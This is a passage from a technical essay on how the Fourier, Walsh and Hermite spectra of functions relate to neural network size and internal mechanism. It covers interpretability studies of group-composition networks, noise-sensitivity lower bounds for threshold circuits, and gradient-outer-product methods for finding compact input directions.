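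Stander and colleagues supported this account with interventions. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron fully test whether the sum is zero. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix algorithm would not lead us to expect. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Their account also explains the sparse Fourier components, because a function that is constant on the right cosets has non-zero coefficients on only a few representations. The earlier observations were therefore correct but consistent with more than one algorithm.

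### What the sparse components left open

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in all the networks they examined and argued that neither determines the mechanism. The trace of the standard matrix contains a single representation, but it reaches its maximum at only one permutation, so it is not constant on cosets. Conversely, many functions constant on cosets mix several representations. Both patterns describe individual neurons and do not explain how the neurons work together.

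Wu and colleagues propose that the neurons with a given representation form a circuit based on a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit has 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. Another representation of S₅, the standard one multiplied by the sign, also has 4 × 4 matrices, but its smallest such set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. The sign representation alone needs two neurons.

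| Representation of S₅ | Basis functions | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons in the smallest complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | not needed | 2 |
| Standard | 16 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard times sign | 16 | 10 | 100 |

The last two rows have the same number of basis functions but differ fourfold in the number of neurons. This difference explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues did not expect. They thought networks would learn the two representations about equally often because both have matrices of the same size, but the networks learned the standard one much more often. Across all the representations, the ranking by how often networks learned each one matched the ranking by the size of its smallest set of vectors, not by the size of its matrices.

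To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. If an explanation captures how the network works, the program can use it to skip most of the calculations and still give a high guarantee. Checking every input took 2.2 seconds per network, while the program based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, and guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them.

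Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices that may be too pessimistic. For many of the failures, however, they found a specific departure from their account. Some networks had no neuron for certain pairs of vectors. In others, the neurons lacked the common projection direction that the account requires, and these networks also had higher loss and larger weights. All of these networks had sparse neurons that were constant on cosets, so networks with the same kind of sparsity can work differently.

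They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

### Sparse neurons in a network that uses everything

Training may produce such sparse neurons for a general reason. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to multiply in any finite group. It proves that each neuron, starting from random weights, converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The proof assumes that the neurons square their inputs, the training data contain every pair of elements, and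 training follows an idealised form of gradient descent.

The proof also covers the coefficients within that representation. For the standard representation of S₅, they form a 4 × 4 matrix, which training drives to rank one. The matrix is then the product of a column and a row, so it has 7 free parameters instead of 16. The neurons that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks also have this form. The trace, by contrast, has a coefficient matrix of rank 4. As with the symmetric tensors of Gaussian functions, the rank provides information that the number of coefficients does not.

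The sparsity in this theorem is that of the neurons and their weights, not of the function the whole network computes. For commutative groups, He, Wang and colleagues show that sparsity can differ as much as possible between the two. With random initial weights, the neurons spread evenly over all the non-trivial representations, which for addition modulo 97 are waves with 48 different frequencies. Each neuron ends up with one frequency, but a very wide network uses all 48 about equally.

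Most of the evidence in the dispute over S₅ also concerns neurons and weights, but Chughtai and colleagues did analyse the scores that their main network gave to the 120 possible answers. The traces of abc⁻¹ in the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance of these scores. The scores are therefore spectrally sparse, but the exact table of answers, which is 1 when c = ab and 0 otherwise, is not. It contains the trace of every representation, with a weight proportional to the size of its matrices. Leaving out the constant, the traces' shares of the table's variance are proportional to 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36, so the sign and standard traces account for only 17/119, or 14 per cent. The network can leave out the rest because it only has to give the right answer the highest score.

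Whether the network computes a sparse function thus depends on whether "the function" means its scores or its final choices. The number of terms also depends on the basis. If each basis function is a product of separate functions of a, b and c, the standard trace is a sum of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 products with equal energy, and the sign adds one more. These 65 products are still very few of the 120³, or about 1.7 million, in the basis.

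### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and one can display each hidden neuron's output as a picture too.

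The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. It produces a picture of a skull, which nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by arranging the first as a standard layered network, replacing its weights with random ones and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two networks' pictures look identical.

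In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. It contains only 24 distinct hidden pictures. In the trained network, the hidden pictures form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer. Changing one weight of the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the trained network distort the picture without a recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because the network builds the same regularity several times, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

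The trained network might look orderly along axes other than its individual neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this by displaying the principal components of the hidden activations and by changing the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These checks do not cover all axes, and Kumar and colleagues judged the results by looking at pictures, not by using a numerical measure. They also compared only a handful of images, chosen from thousands because people found them interesting.

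The experiment shows that two networks can compute the same function with very different internals. Their outputs have the same spectrum, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure it, and the spectrum of a detailed picture may well be diffuse. The experiment therefore does not show that a network computing a spectrally sparse function can have disorderly internals.

### How much freedom a function leaves

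One can calculate this freedom exactly in linear networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whose output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ contains the incoming weights of the hidden units and W₂ the output weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. With enough hidden units, the hidden activations can be almost anything. In one demonstration, a network solves a task about a hierarchy of items while its hidden activations, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant.

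Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs must reproduce its inputs. This function is sparse because each output has only one nonzero coefficient. The simplest solution passes each input through its own hidden unit. Another uses the hidden units h₁ = x₁ + 5x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and recovers the first input as h₁ − 5h₂. Both solutions give the same outputs, but in the second, 96 per cent of the variance of h₁ comes from x₂ if both inputs have equal variance.

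The squared weights of the second solution add up to 54, compared with 4 for the first. Braun and colleagues prove that solutions minimising this sum differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden activations. Rotations and reflections preserve the similarities between activations, so at the minimum the data determine which inputs the network represents alike. Minimising the sum does not make individual units easy to interpret. In the example, h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 also have the minimum sum of 4, although each unit mixes both inputs.

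Braun and colleagues find that requiring robustness to noise in the weights leads to such solutions, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or good performance on new data does not constrain the hidden activations in this way. If we add small independent random errors to all the weights in the example, and the inputs have variance 1, the mean squared error of the solution with h₁ = x₁ + 5x₂ is 13.5 times that of the simplest one. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results.

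Many training procedures penalise the sum of squared weights, which in a linear network favours the constrained solutions. The elephant example shows that a network computing a given function can have strange internals, but not that training usually produces them. Braun and colleagues also compare networks with the same function without measuring its spectrum in a fixed basis.

### Variety from the discovery method

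Some of the apparent variety may come from the way researchers search for a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), examines circuits, meaning small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task when all the others are disrupted. In the copying task they used, a language model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed sample. An automated method removed the connections that hardly affected each model's output. Three runs for each of the five kinds of input in each of five models produced 75 circuits.

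The circuits looked different for rare and common words, but they also differed between repetitions that used words from the same frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared only 38 per cent of their combined connections. Even so, a circuit from one repetition worked as well on another repetition's data as on its own. The accuracy gain from connections found only in one band's circuit was 81 to 97 per cent as large on the other bands as on that band. In all but the smallest model, swapping hidden activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words gave the expected answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

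Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models copy rare and common words in the same way. Several routes through a model can do the same job, and small differences in the data determine which of them the pruning keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. In six of these models, they first confirmed by direct intervention that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than circuits found repeatedly for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

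This is a strong reason to distrust differences between circuits that a pruning method has found only once. It applies less directly to the other evidence, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared several circuits from the same trained model, not separately trained networks. In the parity networks, He, Wu and colleagues tested all 64 sets of hidden units, so they could not have missed a smaller set. In the GPT-2 models, they tested every head and every pair of heads. Exactly one pair passed the 0.9 threshold in each of the five models that differed only in seed. The skull comparison shows every neuron and involves no pruning.

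The dispute over permutations fits the objection better. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. gave incompatible descriptions of the same kind of network because of how they analyzed it. But Wu et al. also found differences between the networks themselves, such as missing neurons, that don't depend on the description.

Part of the objection still stands for the parity networks. The tests establish that the smallest sufficient sets differ in size, but not that the networks use different procedures. A network that stores one bit across two units might update that bit in the same way as a network that stores it across three.

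## What does a spectrum prove about the size of a network?

A function's spectrum may rule out every network below a certain size, or guarantee that a small one exists. It does not determine which network training will produce, because networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside. A large number of non-zero coefficients does not rule out a small network, since a single threshold unit can have a million of them. The degree profile, which records only the total energy at each degree, is more useful for ruling out small networks.

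### Rotating the inputs

If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, replacing f(x) with f(Rx), where R is a rotation, usually changes the individual coefficients. For example, x₁x₂ has a single coefficient of 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (x₁² − x₂²)/2, which equals (h₂(x₁) − h₂(x₂))/√2 and has two coefficients of size 0.71. The energy at degree 2 is 1 in both cases.

The same holds for every function and every degree. The linear combinations of the Hermite functions of degree k or less are exactly the polynomials of degree k or less. By Parseval's identity, the energy of f up to degree k is therefore its mean square minus the smallest mean squared error with which such a polynomial can approximate f. A rotation R changes neither number. Rx has the same distribution as x, so f(Rx) has the same mean square as f(x), and p(Rx) approximates f(Rx) with the same error as p(x)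 approximates f(x) for any polynomial p. Since p(Rx) has the same degree as p(x), and the rotation can be reversed, the smallest error is also the same. The energy up to each degree is thus unchanged, and so is the energy at each degree.

*Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation* (Follain and Bach, 2023) proves a related identity and uses it to fit functions that depend on a few unknown directions. The method penalises each coefficient partly according to its degree, and the penalty favours no direction in advance.

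The proof fails for bits because a rotated bit string is usually not a bit string. For example, rotating (+1, +1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2). Only rotations that reorder the inputs or flip their signs turn every bit string into another bit string. On bits, changing a threshold unit's weights can therefore change how its energy is divided among degrees, as in the earlier example with five bits.

Bits also allow a change of variables with the opposite effect. Let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁x₂ and y₃ = x₁x₂x₃, which are again independent fair bits. As O'Donnell explains, a change of this kind only permutes the Walsh coefficients, so all the measures of spread stay the same, but coefficients can move between degrees. Three-bit parity has degree 3 in the original bits and degree 1 in the new ones, where it is y₃. A bound based on degree therefore applies to networks that read the original bits.

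### Noise sensitivity

The noise sensitivity of a ±1 function f, written NS_δ(f), is the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ, where x is a random string of fair bits and y is a copy of x with each bit flipped independently with probability δ.

It depends only on the degree profile. The product f(x)f(y) is 1 when the outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is 1 − 2NS_δ(f). Now expand f(x) and f(y) in the Walsh basis. Products of two different Walsh functions average to zero. A Walsh function of degree k, evaluated at x and at y, gives a product that averages (1 − 2δ)ᵏ, because each of its k bits contributes a factor that is 1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ. If Wₖ is the energy at degree k, then

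NS_δ(f) = ½ − ½[W₀ + (1 − 2δ)W₁ + (1 − 2δ)²W₂ + …].

In *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces*, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2002) use this formula to derive facts about a function's spectrum from its noise sensitivity. With δ = 0.01, a function has a noise sensitivity of 0.01 if all its energy is at degree 1, and about 0.09 if all its energy is at degree 10. Parity of 100 bits has all its energy at degree 100, so its noise sensitivity is ½(1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 0.434.

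### Why one threshold unit resists noise

Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* that noise rarely changes the output of a threshold unit, whatever its weights and however many inputs it has. They bounded the probability of a change, called the noise sensitivity, by a constant times δ^(1/4). Peres improved the bound to 2√δ in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*. Majority on many bits has a noise sensitivity of about 0.64√δ when δ is small, so the exponent 1/2 is the best possible and only the constant could be improved.

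Let δ = 0.01 and sort the inputs at random into 100 groups. Each group is a random 1 per cent of the inputs, so flipping all the bits in one group has the same effect as the noise. Each group adds some amount to the unit's weighted sum, and this amount is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the amount is large enough that flipping the group changes the output, the output always matches the sign of this amount. Otherwise, it matches half the time. The probability that flipping a group changes the output is therefore the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch.

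The signs of the 100 groups behave like 100 fair coin flips. The output is a single sign, so at best it matches the more common one, which outnumbers the other by 7.96 on average. Dividing by 100 gives at most 0.0796. Empty groups and groups that add up to zero only lower this figure, and a tiny shift of the cutoff removes ties. With 1/δ groups, the difference is of order √(1/δ), and dividing by 1/δ gives order √δ.

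### Counting first-layer units

Suppose a network's first layer consists of m threshold units and the later layers see the input only through them. If no first-layer unit changes its output, nothing downstream can change. The probability that the network's output changes is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities for the m units, which gives NS_δ(f) ≤ 2m√δ, or

m ≥ NS_δ(f)/(2√δ).

Klivans and colleagues prove this with a different constant. It holds for any number of later layers and any kind of unit in them.

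For parity of 100 bits at δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.434/0.2 = 2.2, so the first layer has at least three units. The sharper figure of 0.0796 gives 5.4, so at least six units, and no other choice of δ raises this minimum to seven. A better constant would not help much either. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists the conjecture that, for small δ, no threshold unit is noticeably more sensitive than majority. Using majority's value in place of 0.0796 would raise the minimum only to seven units.

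Units that rarely fire are even less sensitive. A unit that fires with probability p can give different outputs on x and y only if it fires on at least one of them, which has probability at most 2p. A first layer whose units each fire on at most one input in 1,000 therefore needs at least 217 units to compute this parity.

The bound does not apply to networks whose first layer uses other kinds of units. A ReLU unit outputs a number that may change whenever any bit flips, and a single cosine unit can compute parity.

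### How loose the bound is

*Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) describes a simple network for any function that depends only on how many bits are on. For parity of 100 bits, the network needs 100 threshold units in one hidden layer, one for each cutoff between consecutive counts. The noise bound of six is far below 100.

Flipping exactly one random bit gives a better bound than 1 per cent noise because it always changes parity, whereas the noise often flips an even number of bits and leaves parity unchanged. The earlier argument with groups still applies if each of the 100 inputs forms its own group, so a threshold unit again changes with probability at most 0.0796. The first layer therefore needs at least 1/0.0796 ≈ 12.6, which means at least 13 units. For n bits, this bound grows like √n, as the noise bound does.

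Averaging over random inputs cannot prove a lower bound much above √n for parity, because about √n units already compute parity on most inputs. A random string of 100 bits has between 40 and 60 ones with probability 0.965. Twenty threshold units, with one cutoff between each pair of consecutive counts in that range, are enough to compute the parity of all these strings. *Slicing all Edges of an n-cube Requires n^(2/3) Hyperplanes* (2022) uses the same example to explain why a bound beyond √n needs a different choice of inputs.

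Computing parity exactly leads to a geometric problem. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, so some threshold unit in the first layer must give them different outputs. The n-bit strings are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each threshold unit is a flat cut through it, so the cuts together must slice every edge. Yehuda and Yehudayoff (2021) proved in *Slicing the hypercube is not easy* that this takes at least order n^0.51 cuts, the first improvement in fifty years on Patrick O'Neil's bound of order √n. Klein raised the exponent to 2/3, and Sauermann and Xu (2025) raised it to 13/19, or about 0.68, in *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing*, in both cases up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the latest theorem is too small for the bound to be useful at 100 bits.

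Researchers conjecture that the true number grows in proportion to n, but it does not equal n. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026) gives eight cuts that slice all 5,120 edges of the ten-dimensional cube, found with the help of search programs written by a language model. Ten copies of this solution slice the 100-dimensional cube with 80 cuts, where the previous record was 84. These cuts do not automatically give a parity network with 80 first-layer units, because they are only guaranteed to separate neighbouring strings, and the network must separate every pair of strings with opposite parity.

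For functions harder than parity, a first-layer bound gives little information about the size of the whole network. The first layer can use 100 units to copy the 100 input bits, with later layers doing all the computation, so no first-layer bound can exceed 100.

### Networks with low-degree spectra

The same inequality also limits the spectrum of a small network. At a noise level of δ, energy above degree 1/δ adds at least 0.43 times that energy to the noise sensitivity. A function that depends on its input only through m threshold units therefore has little energy at very high degrees. Klivans and colleagues show that at most a share ε of its energy lies above a degree of order m²/ε², and they use this result to learn such functions from random examples. For a single unit, the order 1/ε² cannot be improved, because the majority function attains it.

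Fang and Wang's theorem gives a stricter condition for a single threshold unit, which must have at least 0.551 of its energy at degrees 0 and 1. A ±1 function with less than that needs more than one unit. (*Biased halfspaces, noise sensitivity, and local Chernoff inequalities* (2017) determines how the degree-1 energy scales for units that nearly always give the same output.) Meeting this condition does not show that one unit is enough. For example, a function that equals x₁, except that it equals −x₁ when ten other bits are all on, has 99.6 per cent of its energy at degree 1. No threshold unit computes it, because switching x₁ on raises or lowers the output depending on the other bits.

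Circuits of AND and OR gates obey a much stronger limit if they have few layers. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, allow each gate any number of inputs and also allow negations. For a circuit with s gates in d layers, they prove that the energy above degree t is at most

2s × 2^(−c·t^(1/d)),

where c is a positive constant. The proof fixes a random selection of the inputs at random values. By a result of Johan Håstad, the switching lemma, this very probably simplifies the gates so much that the circuit can lose a layer. After a few rounds, the remaining function depends on only a few of the free inputs. Parity does not simplify in this way, because fixing some of its inputs leaves the parity of the others or its negation.

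Parity has all its energy at degree n, so the theorem implies that a d-layer circuit for it needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/d). *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026) gives a recent proof of the sharper result that the number of wires must be exponential in n^(1/(d−1)).

The theorem does not extend to threshold units, which can compute the parity of n bits with a single hidden layer of n units. A low-degree spectrum does not guarantee a small AND/OR circuit either. Majority has such a spectrum, but Hajnal and colleagues cite earlier proofs that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need more than polynomially many gates to compute it, even when parity gates are allowed.

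### When few coefficients guarantee a small network

For functions of bits, a sparse spectrum gives an upper bound on network size. Suppose a function has s non-zero coefficients besides the constant, all of degree k or less. Each of the s Walsh functions is a parity of at most k bits, which the earlier construction computes with at most k ReLU units. We can place these groups of units side by side in one hidden layer and multiply each group's output weights by the corresponding coefficient, which gives a network with at most s × k hidden units. This bound does not depend on the total number of inputs, so twenty coefficients of degree 5 or less require at most 100 units whether the function has 50 inputs or 50,000.

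The construction also works approximately when the other coefficients are small but not zero. If the s coefficients hold all but a fraction ε of the energy of a ±1 function, the network has a mean squared error of ε. The sign of its output is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, because the squared error is at least 1 wherever the sign is wrong.

The bound can be far too high. For majority on 11 bits, the construction uses 5,632 units, although one threshold unit is enough. The bound also depends on the inputs being bits. With Gaussian inputs, the rank bound on width shows that a single coefficient can require exponentially many units in one hidden layer.

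Moreover, the bound guarantees only that a network of this size exists, not that training will find it.

### The inner product modulo 2

The inner product modulo 2 takes two strings of k bits, a and b, and checks whether the number of positions in which both have a 1 is even or odd. Let the output be +1 for even and −1 for odd. For k = 1, the function in terms of ±1 inputs is

½ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

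which has four coefficients of size ½. For larger k, the function is a product of k such brackets with separate inputs. Multiplying out gives all 4ᵏ Walsh functions, each with a coefficient of size 2⁻ᵏ. When k is 10 there are 1,048,576 coefficients of size 1/1,024.

The all-bits-on function has an equally even spectrum, but it hardly ever differs from a constant. The inner product, by contrast, outputs +1 and −1 almost equally often. For k = 10, no Walsh function or its negation agrees with it on more than 50.05 per cent of inputs.

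Even so, about 2k units in two hidden layers compute it. In the first layer, k units each check one position to see whether a and b both have a 1 there. In the second layer, k units compute the parity of the results. For k = 10, the network has 20 hidden units and the function's spectrum has more than a million coefficients.

A network with one hidden layer of threshold units and small weights needs a number of units exponential in k. Hajnal and colleagues prove this by showing that no single hidden unit can distinguish odd pairs of strings from even ones well enough. The argument is easiest to follow if all weights are −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden unit outputs 1 or 0.

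The output unit's weighted sum must be at least 1 higher on every odd pair than on every even pair, or the reverse, so its averages over the two classes also differ by at least 1. With m hidden units, at least one must therefore fire more often on one class than on the other, by at least 1/m.

But a hidden unit's weighted sum splits into a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b, and the first part takes at most k + 1 values. For each value, the pairs on which the unit fires form a rectangle, meaning all combinations of an a from one set with a b from another. Lindsey's lemma implies that the numbers of odd and even pairs in any rectangle differ by at most 2^(3k/2). The total difference over all the rectangles is therefore at most (k + 1) × 2^(3k/2), while each class contains about 2^(2k−1) pairs. This makes the margin at most about 2(k + 1)/2^(k/2), so m must be at least about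 2^(k/2)/(2(k + 1)).

For two strings of 100 bits, this comes to more than five trillion hidden units. The network with two hidden layers needs only 200, and its weights are also −1, 0 or 1. The noise bound is too weak to show this difficulty. For two strings of 50 bits, the noise sensitivity at δ = 0.01 is ½(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or 0.317, which guarantees only that the first layer has at least four units.

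The lower bounds researchers can prove depend on how the weights are restricted. Hajnal and colleagues show that the number of units remains exponential even if the hidden units' weights can be any size. According to *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015), later work allowed arbitrary weights in the output unit instead, but few lower bounds were known for networks with no restriction in either layer.

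Multiplying the inner product by any ±1 function g(b) of the second string gives a large family of functions. O'Donnell shows that every coefficient of these functions still has size 2⁻ᵏ. Only the signs change, and they encode all the values of g. These functions therefore have the same energies, effective number of coefficients, degree profile and noise sensitivity as the inner product.

The functions with identical energies do not all have small networks, because there are 2^(2^k) choices of g and small networks are too few to compute them all. At most 2^(N²) threshold functions of N bits exist, so networks of M threshold units on 2k inputs, with any number of layers, compute at most 2^(M(M+2k)²) different functions. For k = 60, the inner product needs only about 120 hidden units, but most of the functions with the same energies need more than a million.

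## How can one find a compact computation behind a diffuse spectrum?

The energies in a spectrum cannot distinguish functions that small networks can compute from those that they can't. A function's gradient is more useful for finding one common kind of compactness, in which the output depends on only a few directions in input space. Averaging the outer product of the gradient with itself over the inputs gives a matrix called the average gradient outer product. Its eigenvectors suggest a rotation of the inputs that may make the spectrum sparse.

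### The gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) of a function of d inputs is the column of its d partial derivatives at x. Multiplying this column by its own transpose gives a d × d matrix. The gradient outer product is the average of that matrix over the inputs:

G = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ].

For any unit vector v, the number vᵀGv is the average squared slope of f along v. So f is steepest on average along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and it does not change along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero.

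For a ridge function g(u·x), the chain rule gives the gradient g′(u·x)u. Every gradient is a multiple of u, so

G = E[g′(u·x)²] × uuᵀ,

which has rank one, with u as its only eigenvector of non-zero eigenvalue. In the 12-input cubic, the gradient is 1 + 0.5s + 0.075s² times the all-ones vector, where s is the sum of the inputs. The square of that factor averages 8.23. All 144 entries of G equal 8.23, one eigenvalue is 12 × 8.23 = 98.76, and the other 11 are zero. If a function depends on r directions instead of one, G has rank r at most.

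With standard Gaussian inputs we can also compute G from the Hermite coefficients, because the derivative of hₘ is √m·hₘ₋₁. The diagonal entry for an input is the sum of all the energies, each multiplied by the degree of its basis function in that input. The trace is therefore the sum of each total degree times the energy at that degree, which is the Gaussian counterpart of total influence. For the cubic it is 43.32 + 2 × 18 + 3 × 6.48 = 98.76. The off-diagonal entries contain products of signed coefficients from different basis functions, so they depend on information that the measures of spread leave out.

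If we rotate the inputs so that the eigenvectors become the axes, keep the first m of them, and drop every term of the expansion that involves any other, the mean squared error is the energy of the dropped terms. This error is at most the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, because each dropped term has degree 1 or more in the discarded inputs, so its energy is included in that sum at least once. Nouy and Pasco (2025), in *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction*, give the same bound, which follows from a general inequality between a function's variance and its average squared slope.

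The guarantee works in only one direction, because G weights energy by degree. For example, the function x₁ + 0.2h₅₀(x₂) has 96 per cent of its variance on x₁ and only 4 per cent on x₂. But G's eigenvalues are 1 for the x₁ axis and 50 × 0.04 = 2 for the x₂ axis, so its leading eigenvector lies along x₂.

### From samples to a rotation

The procedure is to estimate G, compute its eigenvectors, rotate the inputs to make these the axes, expand the function again, and compare the spread before and after. For a trained network the first step is easy, since software can differentiate the network exactly at any input. One non-zero gradient is enough to give the direction of a ridge function. For the cubic, this gives the rotation we already know, which lowers the effective number from 28.6 to about 2.

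This is harder when we have only a limited number of values of f, because then we know neither the gradient nor the spectrum. Yang and colleagues designed their iterative procedure for this case. It first estimates the coefficients with a standard sparse-recovery algorithm, though the estimates may be poor, and computes G from them. It then rotates the sample inputs and estimates the coefficients again from the same function values. If the rotation has made the true coefficients sparser, the second estimate is better, and so is the next G. The loop stops when a further rotation would do little more than reorder the axes. Yang and colleagues had no proof that the procedure converges.

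Standard sparse recovery left an error close to 100 per cent on the cubic. Three rounds of rotation cut that error sharply and six cut it further, but going from six to nine helped less. The gain also depends on how sparse the spectrum is initially. For a wave equation with ten random inputs, whose coefficients were already fairly sparse, reweighting the coefficients worked better than rotation alone, and combining the two worked best.

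*A General Framework for Enhancing Sparsity of Generalized Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2018) extends the procedure to non-Gaussian inputs. Rotating such inputs can make them dependent, and the polynomials can lose their orthogonality. The new formula can still be shorter and therefore useful, but energy shares and effective numbers no longer apply to it.

### Finding the direction before the function

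A theorem about a related method suggests why the loop can start from an estimate with an error near 100 per cent. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, by Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), studies functions of d fair bits that are polynomials in r unknown projections of the input. They fit such a function by kernel ridge regression and compute G from the gradients of the fitted predictor. With about d^(p+δ) examples, where δ lies between 0 and 1, the predictor captures the part of the function up to degree p and little else. The leading r eigenvectors of G still approach the correct subspace as d grows, if the low-degree part varies along all r directions and no single input carries too much of the subspace.

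Zhu and colleagues tested the function h₁(z) + h₄(z) with d = 100, where z is the projection of the input onto one direction. About half of the variance is at degree 1 and half at degree 4. Kernel ridge regression needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples to learn the degree-4 part, but it needs far fewer to learn the degree-1 part, which already points along the right direction. In their experiments, the angle between the leading eigenvector and the true direction became small while the prediction error was still large. They then repeatedly stretched the inputs along the leading eigenvectors and refitted the predictor. This loop, known as a recursive feature machine, improved both the direction and the predictions over five rounds. Yang and colleagues use a similar loop, but they rotate the inputs instead of rescaling them.

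The condition on the low-degree part is essential, because a predictor restricted to low degrees could not find the direction if the target were h₄(z) alone. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves a failure in one setting with Gaussian inputs, where the relevant subspace accounts for a vanishing share of the trace of G. Averaging the fitted predictor's gradients over unlimited fresh inputs does not help there, because the predictor varies mostly along irrelevant directions.

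### Where rotation fails

The gradient of x₁² + … + x_d² is 2x. For standard Gaussian inputs this makes G four times the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. No other method can find a better rotation, because rotating x leaves its squared length unchanged and the function therefore has the same d equal coefficients on every set of axes. Yang and colleagues named this function as the extreme case in which their method does not help. Yet its output depends on a single quantity, the squared length of x. The same is true of any function h(|x|²), however complicated h is.

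One way around this is to look at gradients locally. The gradient of the sum of squares at any point lies along the line from the origin to that point, so each point has one important direction, but that direction varies between points. *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning* (Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues, 2026) averages the gradient outer product only over data near the point where a prediction is wanted. The method uses the result to stretch the neighbourhood along directions in which the function barely changes, then repeats the process. On functions whose one important direction varies in this way, it predicted better than two-layer neural networks.

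The other approach is to allow nonlinear features. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) tested a function of 20 variables that depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A few linear projections could not approximate it well, but when the method could use quadratic features, a single quadratic feature was the best choice. However, every function depends on a single nonlinear feature, its own output, so finding one feature means little unless that feature is simple.

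Rotation can make the spectrum sparser even when the eigenvalues are equal, although Yang, Wan and colleagues write that it cannot. For example, (x₁² − x₂²)/2 has two coefficients but becomes the single term x₁x₂ when we rotate the axes by 45 degrees. Its gradient is (x₁, −x₂), so G is the identity matrix, and we cannot find this rotation from it.

Unequal eigenvalues can also mislead someone looking for a network's neurons. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) considers ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), whose two neurons point along the input axes. Each partial derivative equals 1 with probability 1/2, and both equal 1 with probability 1/4, so G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each at 45 degrees to both neurons. With Gaussian inputs, rotating to these axes makes the spectrum sparser, lowering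 the effective number from 3.4 to 1.8, because the linear parts of the two neurons merge into one coefficient. G can identify the subspace that the neurons span, but not their directions within it.

| Function of standard Gaussian inputs | Eigenvalues of G | Effective number before rotation | After rotating to the eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12-input cubic | 98.76 and eleven zeros | 28.6 | 2.05 |
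| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 0.75, 0.25 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| x₁² + … + x₁₂² | 4, twelve times | 12 | 12 |
| (x₁² − x₂²)/2 | 1, 1 | 2 | Undetermined |

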